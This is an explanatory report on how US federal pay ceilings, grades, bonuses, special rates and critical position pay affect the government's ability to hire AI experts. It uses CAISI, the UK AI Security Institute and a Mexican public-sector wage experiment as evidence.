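# Federal pay ceilings and the hiring of AI experts into the US government

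## How federal pay ceilings work and how far they fall below AI industry pay

US law limits what most federal employees can earn, and AI companies pay many of their technical staff several times that limit. Several policy organisations argue that the limit therefore keeps AI experts out of government.

Agencies want AI experts to test AI systems, judge the ones they buy and advise on matters like export controls. Whether pay stops these experts from joining depends first on which pay limit applies, since there is more than one and the dollar amounts differ. Some comparisons with industry also set a federal salary against a private package that includes stock.

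### Grade, step and locality

Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule (GS), a scale of 15 grades with 10 steps each that Congress created in 1949. Scott Kupor, a sharp critic of the scale, directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. In *Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome*, Kupor (2025) explains that most federal jobs were clerical and routine when the scale was created, so it made sense to base pay on the job and ignore differences between the people doing it.

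The grade reflects the responsibilities of the post. In Kupor's example, a GS-9 program manager coordinates projects, while a GS-15 program manager leads large and complex programs. Steps are raises within a grade, given for time served and an acceptable annual rating, which about 99.7% of employees get. In OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026), base pay runs from $22,584 at the bottom of GS-1 to $164,301 at GS-15, step 10.

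Locality pay comes on top, as a percentage of base pay that depends on where the job is. It varies by place and not by occupation, so a machine learning engineer and a budget analyst at the same grade and step in the same city normally earn the same. (OPM can approve higher "special rates" for groups of jobs that are hard to fill.)

### Where the scale stops

The ceilings on lower federal pay scales are rates from the Executive Schedule (EX), a separate five-level scale for Cabinet secretaries and other top officials. The amounts here are from OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), and the GS limits are from OPM's fact sheet *Maximum GS Pay Limitations*. The two limits for senior technical posts outside the GS grades are from a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

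| Level | 2026 rate | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EX-I | $253,100 | Salary, bonuses and awards together, for most GS employees |
| EX-II | $228,000 | Salary in senior-level and scientific posts, where the agency has a certified appraisal system |
| EX-III | $209,600 | Salary in the same posts without a certified system |
| EX-IV | $197,200 | GS salary including locality pay or a special rate |
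| EX-V | $184,900 | GS base pay alone |

The EX-IV rate, $195,200 in 2025, is the ceiling that matters most for hiring. The EX-V limit currently has no practical effect because the highest GS base salary is about $20,000 below it. A GS employee's salary is therefore the smaller of base pay × (1 + locality percentage) and the EX-IV rate.

Take an engineer at the very top of the scale, GS-15, step 10, who works in San Francisco. Locality pay there is 46.34%, so the formula yields

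$164,301 × 1.4634 = $240,438.

The engineer gets $197,200. The difference is $43,238 a year, or 18% of the formula salary.

An employee can hit the ceiling before reaching the top of the scale. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026), which covers the San Francisco area, lists the capped salary of $197,200 for GS-14 from step 9 up and for GS-15 from step 3 up. Someone promoted from GS-14, step 10, to GS-15 therefore takes on a bigger job without a raise. The ceiling matters less where locality pay is lower. The base table implies that a GS-15 employee at step 10 reaches it wherever locality pay exceeds about 20%, while one at step 1 would need locality pay of 56%. Even in San Francisco, a GS-15 employee at step 1 earns $184,950, which is below the cap.

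### Bonuses and overtime

A second limit restricts how much an agency can add to a capped salary with bonuses. Under this aggregate pay limit, a GS employee's salary, bonuses, awards and allowances for the year may not together exceed the EX-I rate. The San Francisco engineer on $197,200 can therefore receive at most $55,900 in additional payments.

Premium pay, which includes overtime, has a tighter limit. It cannot raise an employee's pay above the greater of EX-V and the local salary for GS-15, step 10. In San Francisco, that salary is capped at $197,200. An engineer already earning that much cannot receive any premium pay, even in an emergency, when the limit applies to pay over the whole year instead of each two-week pay period.

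A small group of senior staff have a higher limit on aggregate pay, up to the vice president's salary, if their agency has a certified appraisal system. The group includes members of the Senior Executive Service (the top career managers) and staff in senior-level and scientific posts.

### Why the ceiling catches more people over time

When a salary scale rises faster than the ceiling above it, people at different levels of responsibility end up on the same salary. This is usually called pay compression. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) treats the resulting maximum as a given. The common explanation in Washington, that Congress will not raise its own pay, is partly wrong.

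As early as about 1980, GAO, the audit office of Congress, described an "informal link" between congressional salaries and EX-II: when members held down their own pay, they also held down executives' pay. In *Pay Caps*, a 2023 Government Executive interview, Jason Briefel of the Senior Executives Association, which lobbies for senior federal managers, went further. He said that the law itself ties the Executive Schedule to congressional pay, and that Congress has frozen its own pay for years.

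Congress has frozen pay for certain senior political appointees, but the freeze does not set the ceilings. OPM's *Updated Guidance Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials* distinguishes the payable rates, which the covered appointees actually receive, from the official EX rates. Congress froze only the payable rates, and the ceilings follow the official ones. According to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, the official rates rose by 1.0% in January 2026, the same as GS base pay. Between 2023 and 2026, EX-IV rose about 7.5%, from $183,500 to $197,200, and the highest GS base salary rose by almost exactly as much.

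The ceiling has kept up with base pay, but it has no locality component. Whenever locality percentages rise, formula salaries in expensive cities grow faster than the EX-IV rate, and another step or two reaches the ceiling. Congress could allow higher salaries by voting a larger increase in EX rates or by ending the link between the two scales. A larger increase would also raise the official salaries of Cabinet secretaries and their deputies, which is awkward for members of Congress to vote for while they refuse to raise their own.

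Congress has made exceptions. A 2008 law raised the cap for GAO employees by one level, to EX-III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Schedule IV Pay Cap on General Schedule Compensation*. Briefel estimated that the general cap affected "tens of thousands" of people, mostly at GS-14 and GS-15 in and around some 30 cities, but acknowledged that exact data did not exist.

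### The proposed freeze for 2027

In late August 2026 President Trump told the House speaker that most civilian federal employees would get no raise in January 2027. Federal law enforcement officers would get 3.8%, according to Government Executive's *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers* (2026). Under a 1990 law, much larger raises take effect automatically unless the president acts by the end of August. In 2027 they would have been 3.1% across the board plus an average of 20.6% in locality pay, according to FEDmanager's *President Trump Proposes 2027 Federal Pay Freeze, 3.8% Raise for Law Enforcement*.

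Congress can override a president's pay plan, usually through a spending bill. It did so in 2019, with a 1.9% raise backdated to January. The House's 2027 spending bills contained no raise. On November 19, Wagner (2026) reported in *Unions call for 3.8% pay raise as part of funding deal* that Democrats and employee groups were preparing to fight for one in the year-end negotiations. A week later, the administration still planned a freeze, according to Federal News Network's *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump’s federal pay freeze* (2026). The decision becomes final when the president signs an executive order on pay, normally in December.

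A freeze would also hold the ceilings in place, because the law does not let EX rates rise by a larger percentage than GS base pay. The San Francisco engineer would lose no more than about $6,100, because the automatic raises would have lifted the EX-IV cap by at most 3.1%, and the cap would have blocked the rest of the engineer's raise. Employees in the middle grades, who are far below the cap, stand to lose much more.

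Some evidence suggests that pay freezes drive educated staff away. *'Critical employees will begin to retire'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a 2014 analysis of the 2011 to 2013 freezes by RAND, a research organisation. RAND estimated that retention fell by 7.3% among Defense Department civilians with at least a bachelor's degree. Because the estimate covers the retention of graduates in general, it doesn't show how an AI researcher would respond to a job offer.

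### When the grade is the problem

The ceiling does not affect many younger candidates, because the rules on qualifications place them far below it. In *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maya, a fictional data science graduate with two years of experience building machine learning models and an internship at a defence-related laboratory. A mid-tier technology firm offers her $145,000 with equity and a signing bonus. The Pentagon advertises a GS-7 post at $55,000, since a candidate without a master's degree typically cannot enter above that grade.

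Maya is a hypothetical example, but the federal salary is realistic. GS-7, step 1, pays $43,106 before locality pay and $63,081 in San Francisco. Kupor makes the same complaint about a brilliant software developer who drops out of college, saying that many grades have degree and length-of-service requirements that count for more than the developer's ability.

Raising the EX-IV ceiling would not help Maya. The top step of GS-7 in San Francisco is $82,007, less than half the ceiling. The private offer of $145,000 is also well within the General Schedule, at about the level of a GS-13, step 4, in that city. The government could legally pay someone with Maya's skills a similar salary, but it would need a way to put Maya in a higher grade, which depends on how agencies judge qualifications.

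### How large the gap is

The ceiling keeps the government from matching what leading AI companies pay the people they want to hire. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, states that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive total compensation of twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. If that cap is taken to be the 2026 EX-IV rate, these multiples come to roughly $394,000 and $986,000.

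These multiples slightly overstate the gap, because total compensation normally includes salary, bonus and equity, whereas EX-IV limits only salary. The aggregate limit of $253,100, which also covers bonuses, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the new PhD gets about 1.6 times the federal maximum and the senior researcher about 3.9 times. Equity in a private company is also hard to value, since the holder often cannot sell it freely and may have to give up most of it on joining the government.

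The memo's word "frequently" is also imprecise, and its multiples are round numbers. The memo uses the pay gap to argue for a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory run by an outside body whose staff would not be civil servants, so a larger gap strengthens its case. The figures may still be right, and are best read as an informed estimate of what sought-after researchers get.

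In a March 2026 piece for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Mahmood compares median pay at AI companies with the federal maximum. Mahmood puts the median for software engineers, a broader group than the researchers, above $500,000, which is about two and a half times EX-IV and twice the aggregate limit. The figure comes from an undated page on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees who choose to submit it. Mahmood does not break the figure down, and Levels.fyi's headline numbers usually add stock and bonus to salary, so the same caution applies as with the researchers' pay. A median of voluntary submissions can also be higher or lower than the true median, particularly at young companies with few entries.

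Mahmood's more dramatic examples don't show what an ordinary candidate would give up by taking a federal job this year. Meta has reportedly offered one package worth as much as $1.5 billion, but that is an extreme case. More than 80% of Nvidia's staff have become millionaires, but much of their wealth came from the rise in the company's share price after they joined.

Other evidence also suggests that federal pay falls short, but it doesn't measure the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites RAND interviews in which one private-sector recruiter reported paying software engineers more than any GS-15 or senior executive may legally earn. OPM acknowledges in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) that even the EX-I rate has not kept pace with private pay for certain exceptional skills. OPM was explaining why the president had approved salaries of up to $400,000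 under critical position pay, an exception for named posts. It was referring mainly to investment professionals and engineers for work on supply chains.

The gap depends heavily on which employer is used for comparison. A GS-13 salary can match the offer from Maya's mid-tier firm, but the median engineer in Mahmood's comparison earns about twice what any ordinary GS employee can receive in salary and bonuses combined. People who say the government cannot pay "AI talent" are combining two quite different labour markets.

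The EX-IV ceiling accounts for only part of the gap with pay at the leading AI companies. If Congress abolished the ceiling and changed nothing else, the San Francisco engineer at GS-15, step 10, would earn $240,438, still less than half of Mahmood's median. A new GS-15 at step 1 would earn the same $184,950 as now. Base pay on the General Schedule is too low to compete with these companies, so matching them would require paying people outside the normal grades and steps.

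## Whether pay is what keeps AI experts out, and what else candidates weigh

The argument that pay ceilings keep AI experts out of government rests on four premises:

1. Federal offers under the ceiling are far below what AI experts can earn elsewhere.
2. The people the government needs turn down federal jobs for that reason.
3. A raise that is politically realistic would change their minds.
4. The government needs these people as employees, and could not get the same work from contractors, visiting researchers or outside laboratories.

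The pay comparisons support the claim that federal offers are low, at least for staff at the leading AI companies. There is less evidence that candidates refuse federal jobs because of pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the pay gap a structural deterrent to people starting their careers and says it drives others out later. Mahmood argues from the size of the gap but gives no figures on refused offers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* (2025) instead blames slow hiring and poor assessment of candidates.

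### CAISI's record

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a good test of whether pay keeps AI experts out of government, because it needs the same specialists as the AI companies whose models it evaluates. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Since October 2026, news reports have called it CAISSI.

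In December 2025 CAISI was looking for a research scientist to work in Washington or San Francisco. The salary range in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* was $120,579 to $195,200, and the top figure was that year's EX-IV ceiling.

CAISI had already hired good people on such terms. In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, told the White House that the AI Safety Institute had "already acquired a strong initial technical team". IFP listed NIST's pay scales among the agency's advantages because they were high compared with much of government. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, wrote on leaving that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill, according to Fortune (2025). The director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025)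 that most of the NIST experts who understood catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector.

All three had reasons to praise the team: IFP wanted it to have a bigger national security role, Kelly had led it, and the Center for AI Policy was trying to stop layoffs. None reported how many candidates had said no. But the institute did recruit these people, which would be hard to explain if the pay ceiling were an absolute barrier.

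The UK's AI Security Institute is a second example. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is within about $2,000 of the current EX-IV rate. The Star describes recruitment as a challenge, but also reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Technology salaries are generally higher in the US than in Britain, so the same offer may be less attractive in San Francisco. Even so, I don't think the salary limit explains why CAISI is so much smaller.

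 The most obvious one is money.

A detailed 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) put CAISI's budget at about $15 million and its needs at $84 million or more. The $15 million includes part of a temporary loan. CAISI's regular allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP assumes that a technical employee on $195,200 costs about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. If CAISI paid each person much more on the same budget, it would have to employ fewer people.

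IFP thinks the ceiling matters for senior staff. It expects CAISI's scientists and engineers to need at least GS-15 pay, and senior researchers and team leads to need more than the GS-15 cap. But it points to existing exceptions, such as NIST's senior scientific posts and the excepted service (jobs outside the standard competitive hiring rules), and it mainly asks for a larger budget.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) also recruits AI experts for government. In its March 2026 job notice, *Talent Lead*, it warned applicants that much of this work is "high-volume and low-conversion". IFP did not blame pay for the low conversion. The job included helping people understand what government posts exist and where their skills are most needed, so some experts may never get as far as comparing salaries.

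### Who a raise could win over

Raising the ceiling would matter most to people whose current pay is a little above what the government can offer. Critics often object, correctly, that no federal salary can match a package worth millions, but many useful candidates don't have such packages.

The table shows how a two-year tour in government would change the pre-tax earnings of a software engineer who earns $500,000 a year and a university researcher who earns $180,000. It assumes that their current pay would otherwise stay flat, and leaves out benefits, moving costs and changes in the value of stock.

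| Federal salary | Engineer on $500,000 | Researcher on $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (EX-IV) | loses $605,600 | gains $34,400 |
| $253,100 (EX-I) | loses $493,800 | gains $146,200 |
| $400,000 | loses $200,000 | gains $440,000 |

Raising the engineer's pay from EX-IV to EX-I would reduce the loss by $111,800, or about 18%. A senior researcher earning five times the EX-IV rate, as in the Federation of American Scientists comparison, would lose nearly $1.6 million, and the same raise would reduce that loss by only 7%. The $400,000 salary would substantially reduce the engineer's loss, but the president approved it mainly for investment posts.

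The university researcher would already earn more at the EX-IV rate, so the ceiling is not the obstacle. The starting grade and step could be, because at GS-15, step 1, in San Francisco, the researcher would earn only $4,950 a year more.

A higher federal pay ceiling is more likely to make a difference for senior nonprofit staff. The Institute for Progress offered $110,000 to $250,000 in *Sourcing & Programs Staff*, a posting for someone to help bring AI experts into government. A person at the top of that range would lose $52,800 a year by moving to a federal job at EX-IV, but would gain $3,100 at EX-I. Early-career engineers like Maya need a higher grade rather than a higher ceiling.

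### A wage experiment in Mexico

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) used an experiment in Mexico to study how applicants for public jobs respond to pay. In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents for poor and often violent regions. It advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41.

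The higher wage attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. They also scored slightly higher on a measure of public service motivation, which is evidence against the worry that better pay attracts people who care less about the work.

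The programme then made job offers to randomly selected applicants who had passed an IQ threshold. Of these, 42.9% accepted at the lower wage. The higher wage raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points, to 58%. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated a labour supply elasticity of around 2, meaning that a 1% increase in pay brings in about 2% more workers.

A raise from EX-IV to EX-I would be 28%, not far from the 33% difference between the Mexican wages. But the Mexican offers were close to applicants' previous wages, which averaged 4,276 pesos, between the two offers. The university researcher and the nonprofit recruiter are in a fairly similar position to those applicants. For the engineer on $500,000, EX-IV is 39% of current pay and EX-I is 51%, and the experiment did not test offers that low relative to previous pay. The Mexican jobs were also quite different from AI research, and the study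 did not measure how well the new agents performed.

Higher pay also made up for unattractive features of the Mexican jobs. At the lower wage, candidates were 50 percentage points less likely to accept a post in the least developed municipality than in the most developed one, but at the higher wage the municipality's development made no difference. Better federal pay might similarly compensate some AI experts for delays or an uncertain future, but some obstacles have little to do with salary.

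### Stock and outside pay

People who have already made a lot of money in AI may care less about a few years on a lower salary than about what happens to their stock. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, generally bars federal employees from working on a matter that would directly affect their financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. An employee who owns a lot of stock in an AI company therefore cannot normally test that company's models.

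Mahmood writes that experts hesitate to join because they would have to sell most of their equity in private technology companies, citing a federal ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.402. The regulation also lets employees keep their equity if they stay out of matters that would affect its value or, in some cases, get a waiver. But an evaluator who has to stay out of work on a leading company's models is of little use to CAISI.

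*Building AI surge capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that selling stock is especially unattractive before a short appointment. If the engineer on $500,000 sells $1 million of stock to take the federal job and the price then doubles, the engineer misses a gain of $1 million, less whatever the proceeds earned elsewhere. That could easily exceed the $605,600 in lost pay, and a higher salary ceiling would not remove the risk.

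A former employer or a charity cannot simply make up the difference between a federal salary and a private one, because a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 209, generally prohibits outside payments to regular federal employees for their government work. Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists, partly gets around this by letting participants on leave from a company keep their deferred compensation.

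### Waiting for a job that may not last

Some AI jobs in government require a security clearance. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. An AI expert with another offer may not be willing to wait that long. In September 2026 about 250 prospective hires at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearance, though not all of them were AI experts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The institute also thinks that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage candidates, especially in Silicon Valley.

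Citizenship rules exclude other candidates, whatever the salary. The research scientist job at CAISI was open only to US citizens, and the Institute for Progress noted in 2025 that most PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, though many of them may have become citizens.

Federal jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay, but the cuts of 2025 made them less secure. New employees are on probation, which makes them easier to dismiss. In February 2025, all of NIST's probationary staff, including people at the AI Safety Institute, expected to be fired, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which reported planned cuts rather than actual dismissals. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that about a quarter of federal AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, and many of the people hired were therefore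 still on probation when the cuts began.

NIST has since lost more than 700 positions through resignations and other departures, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year and has 289 left. An engineer considering a two-year tour now has to weigh the chance that it will end early.

### Influence, publishing and later careers

Many people would take a pay cut for more interesting or useful work. The Federation of American Scientists says that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts, despite "drastically lower salaries", because they want more research freedom. It gives no numbers, and the claim supports its case for a new laboratory. But if it is right, some of the people the government wants would accept much less money for the right job.

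CAISI has become less able to offer that kind of job. Its 2025 advertisement for research scientists listed papers for publication as part of the team's work. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier AI models. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

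CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. It then picked Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Burns had been willing to serve, so pay did not keep him out. Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November CAISI still had no permanent director.

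The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people think closer ties to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That could attract candidates who want to influence policy, but it may put off those who want to report their findings independently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing CAISI in law would make it more stable, which might help attract talent.

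Federal service could also help someone's later career, which would make the pay cut easier to accept. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers. These were senior officials, so the finding may not apply to young researchers. But the Institute for Law & AI says restrictions on former federal employees could interfere with their work long after a short appointment ends.

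### Whether the experts have to be employees

The government can get some AI expertise without putting people on its payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs. The Institute for Law & AI thinks keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and recommends a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.

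These alternatives have limits. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but not from for-profit AI companies. Agencies can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. The laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could recruit more freely, but to create it, the Commerce Department would have to show that it had enough in-house expertise to evaluate it.

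The government therefore still needs some AI experts as employees, even if it leaves much of the research to others. If it needs only a few, senior experts, raising pay for a limited number of posts could help as much as raising the ceiling for everyone.

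## Special rates, critical position pay and other ways to pay AI experts more

Agencies can already pay some AI experts more than their grade and step would normally allow. Most of the methods keep pay below the EX-IV ceiling, and many need only the agency's own approval. A few allow pay well above it, but they cover few posts, and the largest recent programme is for investment staff.

### Extra pay below the ceiling

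*Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (Ahuja, 2024) listed the tools that agencies could use for AI staff. Ahuja directed OPM at the time, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for the guide. The table shows the main tools and includes a rule change that took effect in February 2026.

| Tool | Limit | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher starting step | Step 10 of the grade | Agency |
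| Recruitment incentive | 25% of salary per year of agreed service, for up to four years; for a critical need, 50% per year, up to 100% in total | Agency |
| Retention incentive | 25% of salary for one person or 10% for a group; up to 50% for a critical need | Agency, or OPM above the normal limits |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year, $60,000 in total | Agency |
| Special rate | EX-IV | OPM |

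In December 2025, Hinton (2025) reminded agencies in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* that they could still use such tools. Neither official said how many AI experts had received the extra pay.

A higher starting step is the simplest tool, but it doesn't add much. Maya, the fictional data science graduate, could start at $82,007 instead of $63,081 as a GS-7 in San Francisco, still far below the private offer of $145,000. For a researcher who enters at GS-15 there, a higher step adds at most $12,250, because pay reaches the ceiling at step 3.

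Recruitment incentives can be much larger. Agencies used to need OPM's permission to pay more than 25% of salary a year, but under OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025) they can now approve up to 50% themselves. If an engineer who earns $500,000 accepts a two-year federal job at the EX-IV rate, the agency could promise a full year's salary, $197,200, as a bonus. That would make up about a third of the $605,600 the engineer would lose over the two years.

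The aggregate pay limit leaves room for only $55,900 in bonuses a year. The agency has to defer the rest, generally to the start of the next calendar year. If the job covered two full calendar years, the engineer would still be waiting for $85,400 of the bonus when it ended.

One agency asked OPM to restrict the larger bonuses to agencies with documented critical needs, so that it would not be "competing with everyone". OPM refused, saying that agencies know their own needs best. The agency's concern was reasonable, because a bonus that only draws a candidate from one agency to another does not help the government as a whole.

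Loan repayment is poorly suited to short appointments because employees must agree to stay for at least three years and repay the money if they leave early. Agencies can also give performance awards of up to $25,000, and OPM recently made these easier to use, according to Newhouse's *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (2026). These awards are more useful for keeping good staff than for attracting them.

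### Special rates and the Veterans Affairs experiment

Under 5 U.S.C. 5305, the lowest special rate for a hard-to-fill group of jobs can be up to 30% above the grade's top base salary. Since the top step pays about 30% more than the bottom one, an employee at step 1 can get at most

1.30 × 1.30 = 1.69 times base pay.

That 69% supplement replaces locality pay, so the actual raise is smaller. In San Francisco, where locality pay is 46.34%, the maximum special rate would raise Maya's GS-7 salary by about 15%, to roughly $72,800. Special rates are also subject to the EX-IV ceiling, so they don't raise the pay of an employee who has already reached it.

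In November 2000 OPM announced special rates covering about 33,000 federal IT workers. OPM (2000) expected the new rates and the coming general raise together to increase most of these workers' pay by 7% to 33%, depending on grade.

In 2022 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and several other agencies proposed a new special rate for IT specialists, and OPM approved it in January 2023. Pay tables obtained by Federal News Network show that the raise shrinks near the ceiling. In Washington, a GS-5 employee at step 1 would get a 27% raise, from $42,870 to $54,360, while a GS-15 employee at step 1 would get 3.4%, from $155,700 to $161,000.

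VA started paying the new rate in July 2023. Its IT specialists got an average raise of 17%, or about $18,000, but around 60 senior staff got no raise because they were already at the cap, according to Federal Times' *IT workers at VA get 17% pay boost to narrow gap* (2023). More than 7,000 people received the raise, so it must have cost at least $126 million a year. The rate is for IT specialists generally, not AI experts specifically, but it gives some idea of what higher pay can do for federal technical staff.

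VA reported that by late 2023 it had reduced attrition by nearly 10% compared with the previous year and hired 1,000 people (Federal News Network, *VA’s IT shop boosts retention through higher pay, more flexible schedules*). It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the raise, which was only a few months old. VA was also offering four-day weeks and mentoring, and big technology companies had been laying people off. VA had already met about 97% of its hiring target for IT specialists by late July, too early for the raise to have made much difference. Federal News Network also reported that more than 80% of new staff were still there after two years, but most of those two years came before the raise.

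Matt Rosendale, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on VA technology, objected that the raise went to 86% of the department's IT office. According to Federal News Network's *House VA Committee leader demands ‘airtight case’ for VA IT employees*, he said hundreds of recipients were budget analysts, executive assistants and other non-technical staff. Rosendale and the full committee's chairman also alleged favouritism toward Microsoft. They said VA's chief information officer, a former Microsoft executive, had three former Microsoft employees as advisers, and that one of them received the special rate without working directly in IT. VA said it would reply to the committee directly.

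Rosendale also complained that VA's 2025 budget, which would have cut spending on IT modernisation by more than 80%, put salaries ahead of technology. The chief information officer answered that the special rate was not a significant part of the budget. The subcommittee's senior Democrat worried that VA would have to employ fewer people to afford the special rate.

Other agencies did not adopt the rate in 2023, mainly because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave them no new money for it. VA could use a 2022 veterans' health law, the PACT Act, which allows it to pay the higher rates until September 2027. The Air Force's chief information officer objected that the rate would cover only one of 31 technical specialties. A special rate for AI would raise the same problem, because agencies would have to decide which of their statisticians, software engineers and analysts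 count as AI staff.

OPM acknowledged in a legislative proposal, *Civil Service Modernization Legislation for Cyber Workforce Positions*, that the EX-IV cap can make special rates ineffective for higher grades in expensive places. The agency asked Congress in the proposal, which uses 2023 pay rates, to raise the cap to EX-II for cyber, science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs. At 2026 rates, that could take the San Francisco engineer's salary from $197,200 to $228,000. OPM also asked for the power to create a separate pay system for cyber staff, with salaries of up to 150% of EX-I, or about $380,000 today. It already had a narrower power to create special pay systems for particular occupations, but had never used it. Congress has not raised the special-rate cap.

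### Critical position pay

Critical position pay can go above EX-IV. Under 5 U.S.C. 5377, OPM can let an agency pay more for a post that needs extremely high expertise and is critical to an important mission. The extra pay can be only as much as the agency needs to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. The law allows up to 800 of these posts across the government, of which at most 30 can be posts that would otherwise be on the Executive Schedule.

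Agencies have stayed far below that limit. In 2025, 15 agencies had permission to use critical position pay for 65 posts, but they reported using it for posts held by only 25 people, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026).

OPM partly blamed its own rules for this. The normal maximum was EX-II, and an agency had to show "exceptional circumstances" to pay up to EX-I. Anything higher required "rare circumstances" and the president's written approval. In April 2026 OPM proposed removing these tests, and the final rule took effect unchanged on August 26. EX-I is now the normal maximum, and OPM's director can approve higher salaries after consulting OMB. A 2006 executive order had already given the director this power, but OPM had never added it to its regulations.

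The new default could raise the San Francisco engineer's salary by $55,900, to $253,100, but that would use up the aggregate limit and leave no room for bonuses that year. The engineer could already receive the same total through bonuses. Unlike bonuses, critical pay counts toward retirement benefits, but only a rate above EX-I would raise the engineer's maximum total pay for a year.

*Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026) requires agencies seeking such a rate to supply market pay data, evidence of recruitment problems and the qualifications of the person they want to hire, and to explain why other pay tools would not be enough. A candidate with a good private offer may not wait while OPM and OMB consider the request. The higher pay is also less secure than a normal federal salary. If an agency has told the employee in advance that the rate is temporary, it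 can later cut the rate, and the employee cannot appeal.

The largest use of critical pay so far is for investment programmes related to national security, not for AI. In May 2026 President Trump approved up to 400 posts for these programmes at salaries of up to $400,000. The White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* describes a need for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals to work on critical minerals and supply chains. OPM said that no earlier administration had sought pay above EX-I under this law. It also planned to let recruits keep their deferred compensation while on leave from private employers, as in Tech Force. If agencies fill all 400 posts at the maximum salary, the pay above EX-I will cost $58.8 million a year.

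The president's memorandum does not mention AI, and in August Kupor still said the 400 posts were for investment programmes. An engineer who assesses AI investments might qualify, but someone who tests AI models at CAISI probably would not.

Agencies can, however, request critical pay for AI experts under the general rule. Kupor's examples of suitable posts include senior IT and cyber executives, chief data officers and "advanced research leaders". Mahmood had suggested in March that OPM use critical pay for AI roles. One commenter on the rule warned that easier approval could bring the government to the 800-post limit sooner, but 335 posts will remain even if OPM allocates all 400 investment posts and keeps the 65 from 2025.

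The bigger obstacle is money. Paying 50 CAISI experts $400,000 each instead of $197,200 would cost an extra $10.1 million a year, about as much as the centre's entire regular allocation. It could also cause resentment, because these experts would earn twice as much as colleagues whose pay is capped and who might be doing similar work.

### Experts outside the General Schedule

The Pentagon has a separate authority to hire Highly Qualified Experts. Mahmood explains that the defence secretary can recruit a limited number of them without following the usual hiring rules and pay them more than the normal range for comparable jobs. Mahmood does not say how many AI experts the Pentagon has hired this way or what they earn.

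Mahmood proposes that Congress create a similar programme for AI, under which agency heads or chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 experts. If two dozen agencies each hired all 20, that would add 480 posts. The programme would also let agencies quickly make offers to people they already know they want to hire.

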